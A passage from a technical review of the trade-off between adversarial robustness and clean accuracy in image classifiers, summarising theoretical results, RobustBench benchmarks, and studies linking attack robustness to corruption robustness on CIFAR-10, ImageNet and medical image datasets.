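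| Both points | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75 |

For general weights, Raghunathan and colleagues show that the extra point increases the clean error exactly when

λ₂(θ₁* − 3θ₂*) > λ₁(3θ₁* − θ₂*).

With the weights above, this reduces to λ₂ > 3λ₁. The problem arises because the learner treats all weights alike when it looks for the shortest solution, although errors in the second weight matter ten times as much. If both features varied equally, the extra point would lower the error from 1 to 0.5. If the training points covered all three directions, the learner would recover the true weights exactly. So the harm in this example comes from too little data combined with a poor rule for choosing the weights that the data don't determine.

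Their remedy is robust self-training, a method from earlier work that uses unlabelled inputs. It has two steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on the labelled data, and use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a new model on both sets, with a penalty for wrong answers and a penalty for answers that change under attack.

Robust self-training uses the unlabelled inputs to find which features vary most, and the ordinary model's labels to keep the new model close to the ordinary one where that matters for clean error. In the example, it chooses, from all the weights that fit both points, those whose predictions on new data are closest to the ordinary model's. These weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), and their clean error is only about 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise in the targets, and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training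 never has a higher clean error than ordinary training. Its error under attack is also no higher than its clean error.

Results on CIFAR-10 only partly match this. Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, a large web collection, to adversarial training at ε = 8/255. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. But ordinary training with the same unlabelled images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, 4.6 points higher than adversarial training.

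The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the attack. When the adversary could rotate and shift the images, training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 95.0% clean accuracy, slightly more than the 94.6% from ordinary training. Robust self-training raised this to 95.8%.

### When a robust rule needs far more data

In other tasks, the training data may contain almost no information about the robust rule. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove a "No Free Robustness" theorem about this. For any number of training examples n, there is a family of two-class tasks with three properties:

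- Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning method finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
- Whatever the learning method, its robust accuracy is below 51% on average over the family.

The construction resembles Nakkiran's task with a hidden label. Each input has d − 1 large features, each independently +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. A fixed function φ of the large features determines the label, and the tiny feature is δ times the label. Reading the sign of the tiny feature gives perfect clean accuracy, but an adversary with budget δ can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute φ. The function in Nakkiran's task takes too long to compute, whereas φ could be any function, so the learner can only learn its value for each combination of features by seeing an example.

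For n = 50,000, the theorem uses d = 23, so there are 22 large features and about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the others, a learner without the tiny feature can only guess, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.012 + 0.988/2, or about 50.6%. To reach 99%, the training set would have to cover 98% of the combinations, which takes about 16 million random examples. Each additional large feature doubles the number of examples needed.

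The labels of photographs are surely not arbitrary functions of their large features, so the theorem does not give a data requirement for CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version of the problem in that dataset. They split the images into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 components together account for only about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network given only these components labelled about 85% of test images correctly.

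They then combined the small components with the 16 largest ones and left out everything in between. An ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy on this data, but a robust one reached only 35% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Another of their robust networks reached 61.7% on full images. So CIFAR-10 contains small patterns that generalize well but are of little use to a robust classifier.

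Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about five points. The networks could already fit the training images robustly and failed mainly on new ones, which supports the explanation that robustness is hard to learn because training data is limited.

### Stability and the number of parameters

A network may also need to be larger to be robust. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, measure a classifier's stability as the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider classifiers that fit their training data better than any classifier in the class can do on new data. With n training examples, d input values and p parameters, where p is at least n, they prove that in high dimensions the stability of such a classifier is at most of order

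√( p / (nd) ).

If p is about equal to n, this is 1/√d, which shrinks as images get larger. To keep the average distance from shrinking, p must grow in proportion to nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, but the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this number can't be used as a minimum for p.

The proof assumes that the inputs spread out in a regular way, as in a normal distribution. If images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, the relevant d is smaller. The proof also assumes that every classifier in the class makes some errors on new data, for example because of wrong labels, so the theorem does not apply to a class that contains Yang and colleagues' perfect classifier. Stability is not the same as robust accuracy at a fixed budget, because the average distance to the boundary can be large even when many images lie very close to it.

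In von Berg and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable, though the gains levelled off at larger widths. The fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 had a test accuracy of only about 50%, so we can conclude little from these experiments about the best image classifiers. Size alone also does not guarantee robustness, though it is necessary. Prach and Lampert's networks were large enough to fit the training images robustly, but this did not make them robust on new ones.

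### Existence is not the same as learning

Even if a network is large enough, training may produce the wrong solution. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) describes data distributions for which two networks of the same design make no errors on the training and validation data. One is stable, while almost any small change can make the other fail on nearly half of the data. Their weights can be arbitrarily close, and both minimise the loss, so ordinary training does not favour the stable one.

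Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) give a different reason for failure in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. They prove that, for certain problems, training a network with a fixed architecture can only produce inaccurate or unstable classifiers, even though accurate and stable networks exist. Those networks need dimensions that vary with the input.

Computation can be an obstacle too. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph, describes tasks where a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to identify it, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find it.

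Adversarial training penalises unstable answers on the training images, but it can fail on new images even when a perfectly robust classifier exists, as Montasser (2026) explains in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. He cites an earlier proof that, for a very simple class of classifiers, no method that returns a single member of the class can reliably learn robustness.

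A majority vote can get around this. Suppose an adversary can choose from 1,000 changes to an image, and each of 101 adversarially trained classifiers fails on just one of them, with no two failing on the same change. The adversary can fool any single classifier on this image, but each change fools at most one of the 101, so their majority vote is always right.

Montasser proves that such votes can learn robustly from surprisingly little data. The amount needed depends on the VC dimension V of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of examples needed for a robust error of at most α grows like V/α, as in ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove the same with a different voting method and extend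 the result to classes without a perfectly robust classifier.

This does not contradict the No Free Robustness theorem. In the theorem's task, one simple rule is enough for clean accuracy, but the class that contains the robust classifiers has to include every function of 22 features, which gives it a VC dimension of about 4.2 million. So robustness can require far more data if the robust rule belongs to a much larger class than the fragile one.

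The vote can also require many adversarial training runs. Montasser proves that some classes with a VC dimension of 10 need at least 2,047, however much data is available, although many common classes need far fewer. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would improve robustness in practice.

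## What adversarially trained classifiers lose on clean images

Measurements since 2018 show how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy on real images, and how this loss varies with the perturbation budget, the training data and the network. In this section, robustness means adversarial robustness unless stated otherwise.

### Small and large training sets

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as they added images, and beyond some point adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. They suggest that adversarial training acts as a form of data augmentation when data is scarce. A network with few examples picks up chance patterns, and training it to ignore small changes to the images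 removes some of those patterns. With more data, there are fewer chance patterns to remove, and adversarial training also suppresses patterns that do predict the label.

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. The table shows results for the same design trained against ℓ∞ attacks, using either only attacked images or an equal mix of clean and attacked ones.

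| Budget ε | Clean, attacked images only | Under attack, attacked images only | Clean, mixed | Under attack, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

The loss in clean accuracy grows from 2.6 points at the smallest perturbation budget to 12.6 at the largest. At 8/255, mixing clean images into training recovers 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack by 4.4 points, so the size of the loss depends partly on how much robustness the designer wants.

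Tsipras and colleagues see the loss of clean accuracy on full training sets as support for their proof, in which robustness and accuracy conflict even with unlimited data. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and Raghunathan and colleagues later found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. The two results are compatible if the loss first appears as data is added and then shrinks as more is added.

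In a smaller experiment that is closer to the theory, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s and measured how strongly each pixel correlates with the label. An adversary with budget ε can cancel the average effect of any pixel whose correlation is below ε, and adversarial training gave such pixels no weight. They then trained classifiers without adversarial examples, using only the most strongly correlated pixels. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as in their constructed task. This is good evidence for linear classifiers on digits, but deep networks on photographs could behave differently.

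### Eighteen ordinary ImageNet models

Ordinary networks also differ in how easily an attack fools them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 published ImageNet models, from AlexNet (56.9% clean accuracy) to NASNet (82.7%). These were standard networks, without adversarial training. Su and colleagues picked 1,000 validation images at random and left out those that a model already got wrong. They then searched for the smallest change that would make the model give a randomly chosen wrong label. The attacks succeeded almost every time, so they used the size of the change as the measure of robustness. For six of the models, they fitted the formula

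smallest ℓ∞ change ≈ 0.029 × ln(clean error) + 0.062.

According to this formula, an attack needs to change AlexNet's input by about 0.038, or 10 steps out of 255, but NASNet's by only 0.011, or 3 steps. Halving the clean error reduces the necessary change by 0.02. Su and colleagues conclude that pursuing accuracy has sacrificed robustness.

The choice of models weakens this conclusion. The six models form the study's frontier, so no other model beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. This means that a more accurate model on the frontier must be less robust, or it would beat the less accurate one on both measures. The selection therefore guarantees the direction of the trend, and the study's finding is limited to the trend's shape. MobileNet-0.50-160, which is off the frontier, has a clean accuracy of just 59.1% and is still one of the easiest models to fool. Among the ResNets,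 deeper versions were both more accurate and slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

The formula also can't hold for much better models. It reaches zero at a clean error of 11.8%, which would mean that a correctly labelled image needs no change to get the wrong label. The best ImageNet classifiers have since reached a clean error of 9%.

### Using adversarial images to raise clean accuracy

In 2020, Xie and colleagues published AdvProp, a training method in which adversarial images raise clean accuracy even on a large dataset. It changes batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over a batch of images. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, so statistics computed over both fit neither kind well. AdvProp keeps separate statistics for each kind but uses the same network weights otherwise. At test time, the network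 uses the clean statistics.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, cites AdvProp as an example of how adversarial robustness can help generalization. AdvProp's results suggest that part of the usual loss of clean accuracy comes from the way adversarial training combines clean and adversarial images. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiment, simply mixing the two reduced that loss on CIFAR-10 but did not produce a gain. However, AdvProp's gain is in clean accuracy, and a network that labels clean images better with one set of statistics is not necessarily robust to attack with that same set.

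### Extra photographs and generated images

RobustBench tests published models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It lists several CIFAR-10 models that share the WideResNet-70-16 design but differ in training data. The attack budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and the accuracies under attack are the lowest that any known attack has achieved.

| Year | Added to the CIFAR-10 training images | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
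| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Nothing | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated images | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two models from 2020 give the most direct comparison because they come from the same paper. Extra training photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and accuracy under attack by 8.7 points.

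By 2023, generated images had produced a larger gain without any new photographs. The generators learned from CIFAR-10 itself, so RobustBench does not count their output as extra data. The 50 million images from 2023 came from better generators and helped far more than the 100 million from 2021, so quality seems to matter more than number, though the models also differ in other training details. The 2023 model has the same design as the first one and learned from the same photographs, yet its clean accuracy is 8 points higher, so a large part of the earlier loss must have come from the training method.

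The gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and ordinary networks may have shrunk by less than 8 points, because extra images can help ordinary networks too, as unlabelled photographs did in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments.

Larger networks also raise accuracy, mainly under attack. A 2024 paper reports results for two networks trained with 300 million generated images. WideResNet-82-8 reached 93.11% on clean images and 71.59% under attack, and the larger WideResNet-94-16 reached 93.68% and 73.71%.

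In older models, pretraining (training on another dataset first) was also associated with higher accuracy under attack and almost no change in clean accuracy. A pretrained network from 2019 had 87.11% clean accuracy and 54.92% accuracy under attack, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for an adversarially trained network from 2018. The networks' designs differ slightly, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

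Evidence from the largest datasets is mostly about other kinds of robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks were things such as random changes, masks and the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and none of them searched for the most damaging change within a set limit. On average, ten times more data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Because of the kind of attacks used, we can infer little from these percentages about how much accuracy adversarial training loses on clean images.

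### The gap in 2026

The apparent size of the remaining gap depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. RobustBench's ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy, which suggests a loss of only 1.1 points. However, that network is much smaller and was trained without generated images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the newest from 2024, with several ordinary reference classifiers. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, first from the best ordinary classifier and then, where a published accuracy was available, from an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

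| Dataset and budget | Best ordinary classifier | Average gap to the best | Average gap to the same design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 99.50% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 99.50% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 96.08% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 91.00% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The gap in clean accuracy is largest on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. On ImageNet, the most robust model had 62.12% accuracy under attack and 78.80% on clean images. Its clean accuracy was 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, CoCa, which also learned from captioned images outside ImageNet.

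The last column is a better guide to how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs and more data. It is still imprecise, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from papers and model collections with different training recipes. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses 96.0%, while RobustBench's version has 94.78%. In two cases a robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by about 0.4 points, but different recipes could easily explain such a small margin.

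Comparisons like this measure the loss only under methods that people have tried, so they can't show that every possible method reduces clean accuracy. In 2020, the results for WideResNet-70-16 would have suggested a loss of roughly ten points, but three years later the same design had recovered most of it. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models also rose, from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

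Combining networks can improve the balance further. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, combines a robust classifier with a more accurate, non-robust one and reaches 95.19% accuracy on clean images and 69.71% under attack. That is 1.9 points higher on clean images and 1.0 lower under attack than the 2023 model in the earlier table. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a new form of adversarial training that improves on the standard form both on clean images and under attack. Because it compares two kinds of adversarial training, this result does not show that the loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training has disappeared.

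### Does the last layer cause part of the loss?

A network turns an image into a list of features z. Its last layer usually gives each class i the score z·wᵢ, a weighted sum of the features, and picks the class with the highest score. To test how much this last step matters, Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the layer with one that has a reference point cᵢ for each class and picks the class whose point is nearest to z. The reference points combine long-run class averages with averages over the current batch of images.

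Wang trained a new last layer for each of four robust CIFAR-10 models, keeping their feature weights fixed. Accuracy under attack rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in three models, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. So the last layer affects the balance between robustness and clean accuracy even when the features stay the same, and robustness can increase without a comparable loss of clean accuracy.

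The best of these CIFAR-10 models reached 76.4% under attack, more than the top model on RobustBench. Wang's attacks may be slightly weaker than RobustBench's, though, since the original version of this model scored 74.1% against Wang's and 73.71% against RobustBench's.

Wang's explanation is that weighted sums are more sensitive to small changes in the features than distances are. In an ordinary ImageNet network, z is almost at right angles to the weights of most wrong classes. Their scores are therefore close to zero, and a small change in z changes them by a large percentage. But the label depends on the differences between scores, so percentage changes may not matter much. Also, picking the nearest of several fixed points is equivalent to comparing weighted sums, because

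‖z − cᵢ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·cᵢ + ‖cᵢ‖²,

and ‖z‖² is the same for every class. The nearest point is the one with the highest z·cᵢ − ‖cᵢ‖²/2, which an ordinary last layer with a constant for each class can also compute. The gain must therefore come from the choice of reference points, including their dependence on the batch, and not from distance as such.

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy and measured the effect on its robustness. Inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images raised clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. Under a standard attack that could also change the inserted pixels, accuracy fell from 0.07% to 0.00%. When they reset the inserted pixels after the attack, accuracy rose to 88.11%. They conclude that the network became more accurate by forming sharp decision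 boundaries along the inserted pixels.

We can learn little from this about the usual trade-off, because the original network had almost no robustness to lose and neither network was adversarially trained. The high accuracy after the reset is also misleading, because the attacker did not take the reset into account. An attacker who did would put the whole attack into the real pixels.

### Which images a robust network loses

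Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, gave the 50,000 clean ImageNet validation images to an ordinary ResNet-50 and to one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The two networks gave different answers on many more images than the 6% needed to explain a fall in accuracy from 76% to 70%.

| Correct network | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14% |
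| Only the ordinary one | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Only the robust one | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

The ordinary network's accuracy is 76.15% and the robust one's is 70.4%. This loss of 5.7 points is the difference between the 10.00% of images that the robust network loses and the 4.28% that it gains. Larger budgets mainly increase the losses:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Images lost | Images gained |
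| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.2% | 7.61% | 4.63% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.4% | 10.00% | 4.28% |
| ℓ2, 3 | 62.8% | 16.93% | 3.61% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 72.0% | 8.61% | 4.50% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.9% | 15.90% | 3.62% |

Across 17 robust models of different designs, the losses range from 7.6% to 21.0% and the gains from 3.1% to 5.3%. Larger networks lose less. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the net loss is 16.6 points for ResNet-18, 13.3 for ResNet-50 and 11.6 for a wider version of ResNet-50.

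Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. They call these features natural jammers because they mislead the ordinary network without any attack. Some of the gains and losses probably come from chance variation between training runs, since two ordinary networks trained separately would also disagree on some images. The gained images also vary a lot between models. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the training budget, 40% to 47% of the images gained by either model were gained by both. Between different designs, the overlap was typically below 15%.

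They then tested whether the ordinary network relies on fine detail. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies giving the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies giving fine texture and sharp edges. A low-pass filter keeps only the frequencies up to some radius r, so a smaller r removes more detail. With a filter at r = 30, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only it had labelled correctly. At r = 50, its accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the images that only the robust network had labelled correctly, and fell from 100% to 85.1% on those that both had labelled correctly.

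The starting values of 0% and 100% follow from how the images were sorted, so any change to the images could only raise the first and lower the second. The fall to 23.7% is large enough to suggest that the ordinary network needed fine detail to classify many of the images that the robust one loses. The rise to 31.8% is less convincing, because cropping just 2% from the edges, which leaves nearly all the detail in place, moved 738 of the 2,140 gained images out of that group and 873 others into it. Many of these images may lie close to a decision boundary, where almost any small change can alter the predicted label.

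In a last experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of an image that had misled the ordinary network with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had labelled correctly. If the misleading detail worked by itself, the ordinary network should often have repeated its earlier wrong label. It did so in only 0.17% of pairs. Misleading detail in photographs therefore seems to work only in combination with the rest of the picture, whereas each weak feature in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed task counts towards a class whatever the other features are. The experiment did not test helpful detail, so the fine patterns behind the 5,002 lost images could still resemble those weak features.

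## Whether resisting attacks and resisting corruptions go together

Most proofs of a trade-off concern attacks, while Patch Gaussian is meant to resist corruptions. If classifiers that resist attacks also tend to resist corruptions, the proofs matter for Patch Gaussian too. Ford and colleagues argue that the link is close, because both kinds of robustness depend on how far an image is from the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Later experiments support the link for noise, but much less for other corruptions.

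### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat and that everything beyond it is an error. Let d be the ℓ2 distance from the image to the boundary. Gaussian noise moves the image in all n directions at once, but only the movement straight towards the boundary matters. That part of the noise is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The classifier makes an error when this number exceeds d, which happens with probability

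μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

A 224×224 colour image has n = 150,528 values. If the classifier gets μ = 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, and the nearest error is at a distance d of about 0.23. The noise itself has a length of about σ√n = 0.1 × 388 = 39, nearly 170 times d. For a CIFAR-10 image with the same μ and σ, d is the same but the noise has a length of only 5.5, or 24 times d.

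A classifier can therefore label 99% of very noisy copies correctly and still misclassify an image very close to the clean one. Lowering the error rate further moves the boundary away only slowly. At one error in a million noisy copies, the distance d from the clean image to the boundary is only 0.48.

### How well real networks fit

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used an attack to find the nearest error. Most images were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

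In one ImageNet example, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph (σ = 0.08) "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. However, an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the formula can fit well for one label even when an error with another label is much closer.

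Ford and colleagues conclude that attacks and noise errors are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to give an argument that works for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in noise is μ (below one half), then at least half of the noisy copies of an image are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance from a noisy copy to an error reaches this limit when the boundary is flat, and increasing it further requires a lower error rate in noise. The theorem does not apply to the clean image itself, which could be farther from an error than its noisy copies.

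This suggests that measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is an easy way to test a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

An adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception to the link. It resists small ℓ∞ attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random black pixels covered part of the digit, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round pixels to black or white, much like the robust classifier in Nakkiran's first example. If the threshold is halfway between black and white, this Gaussian noise still turns about one black pixel in twenty white.

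### Conflicting results on photographs

On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, but the effect varied widely by corruption. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 80.2% on frosted-glass blur, and fell from 90.4% to 72.7% on fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% on contrast. Training with Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.1 gave a similar average, 81.2%, but accuracy on contrast fell further, to 58.9%.

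Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the opposite on ImageNet-C. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 29.1% accurate, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. Leaving out the noise corruptions made little difference. They concluded that a model that resists attacks does not necessarily resist common corruptions.

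The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also much less accurate on clean images, at 60.5% against 76.1%. That 15.6-point gap is larger than the 10.1-point gap on corrupted images, so the model's low score on corrupted images may just reflect lower accuracy overall.

Rusak and colleagues also attacked a network they had trained with Gaussian noise. The attacks were very weak, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

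| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training made the network somewhat harder to attack, as the distance formula would suggest, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the network was still much easier to attack than an adversarially trained one. For the ordinary network, random noise typically had to have a length of 39 to cause an error, while an attack of length 0.12 reduced accuracy to 41.1%.

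### The size of the training perturbation

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies used public robust models unchanged, with perturbation budgets chosen for resisting attacks. They trained ResNet-18 networks with many different budgets. Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%. The best result with an ℓ2 budget was 83.4%, at ε = 0.1.

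The table shows how accuracy on some of the corruptions changed with the ℓ2 budget.

| Training budget | Gaussian noise | Frosted glass | Fog | Contrast | All fifteen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary) | 47.1% | 56.6% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 62.7% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 81.5% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
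| 1 | 78.4% | 76.7% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

Training against changes of length 0.1 helps with Gaussian noise whose average length in CIFAR-10-C is between 2.2 and 5.3, and the distance formula may explain why. At σ = 0.1, an image 0.1 from a flat boundary has an error rate of Φ(−1), or 16%. Moving the boundary to a distance of 0.2 lowers the error rate to Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Training against larger changes moves the boundary farther, but few noise errors are left to remove, and the network makes more errors on clean images.

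The formula does not cover fog or contrast, which shift large areas of the picture together instead of changing each pixel at random. Accuracy on both dropped even at the smallest budget and kept falling as the budget grew.

Even small budgets lowered clean accuracy, which fell from 95.1% to 93.6% with the best ℓ2 budget. AdvProp, which keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, kept clean accuracy higher. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, it scored 94.7% on clean images and 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C.

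Perturbation size thus explains much of the disagreement. Rusak and colleagues tested networks trained to resist attacks, and such networks lose too much clean accuracy to do well on corrupted images. Perturbation size doesn't explain everything, because Ford and colleagues saw a gain on CIFAR-10-C with a public robust model, while Kireev and colleagues saw a slight loss at the standard perturbation budget. The networks, training settings and sets of corruptions all differed somewhat.

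The gain was also much smaller on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best ℓ2 budget raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Kireev and colleagues chose the budgets using the test corruptions, but using the four extra corruptions instead gave the same ℓ2 budgets.

### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger link in medical imaging. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, they first tested whether non-robust features predict the label in five collections of small medical images. They attacked each training image until an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, a new network trained on the relabelled images classified 59.2% of the original test images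 correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. It could only have learned to do this from the patterns that the attack had altered.

They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones (ε = 4/255) on clean images and on images with corruptions such as noise, blur and contrast changes. The figures are accuracies averaged over the classes, for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

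| Dataset | Training | Clean | Corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PathMNIST | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features help on familiar data and hurt on shifted data. Networks trained only on non-robust features did badly on corrupted images in most of the datasets, which supports this conclusion. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, where the network trained only on non-robust features did well even on corrupted images, and adversarial training did not give the best result.

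So corruption robustness and clean accuracy can conflict substantially in practice, but these results do not show that they must. Mouton and colleagues did not train any network with augmentations aimed at these corruptions, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap. An augmented network could perhaps have matched 60.90% on corrupted retinal scans without losing ten points on clean ones.

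Besides being corrupted, new images can differ from the training set in their misleading cues. For example, most waterbirds may appear against water in the training photographs but not in the test set. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied this kind of change with theory and artificial data in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Training on attacked inputs often made a classifier rely more on the misleading cue. But training on ℓ∞ attacks made it rely less on the cue when the cue was only moderately common, or when the real feature was easier to learn than the cue.

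### Resisting most changes or all of them

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues worked out what happens to the trade-off when a classifier has to resist only most random changes, as in Zhang and Sun's proof. They count an input as an error if more than a fraction ρ of the changes within the budget lead to a wrong label. With ρ = 0, this is essentially adversarial robustness.

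For two normally distributed classes in d dimensions and an ℓ2 budget ε, they find the best linear classifier for each ρ. Its error exceeds the Bayes classifier's clean error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d for any ρ above zero, but does not shrink for ρ = 0. This is again because a random change is almost parallel to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, resisting 99% of the changes within the budget is only as hard as resisting an adversary with 4% of that budget.

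The earlier example with a common class (90% of inputs) and a rare class shows the effect. The lowest clean error was 7.0%, and the lowest error under attack with ε = 0.5 was 9.9%. Adding 3,071 coordinates of pure noise to each input leaves the lowest error under attack at 9.9%, but the lowest error is 7.2% if the classifier has to resist only 99% of the changes.

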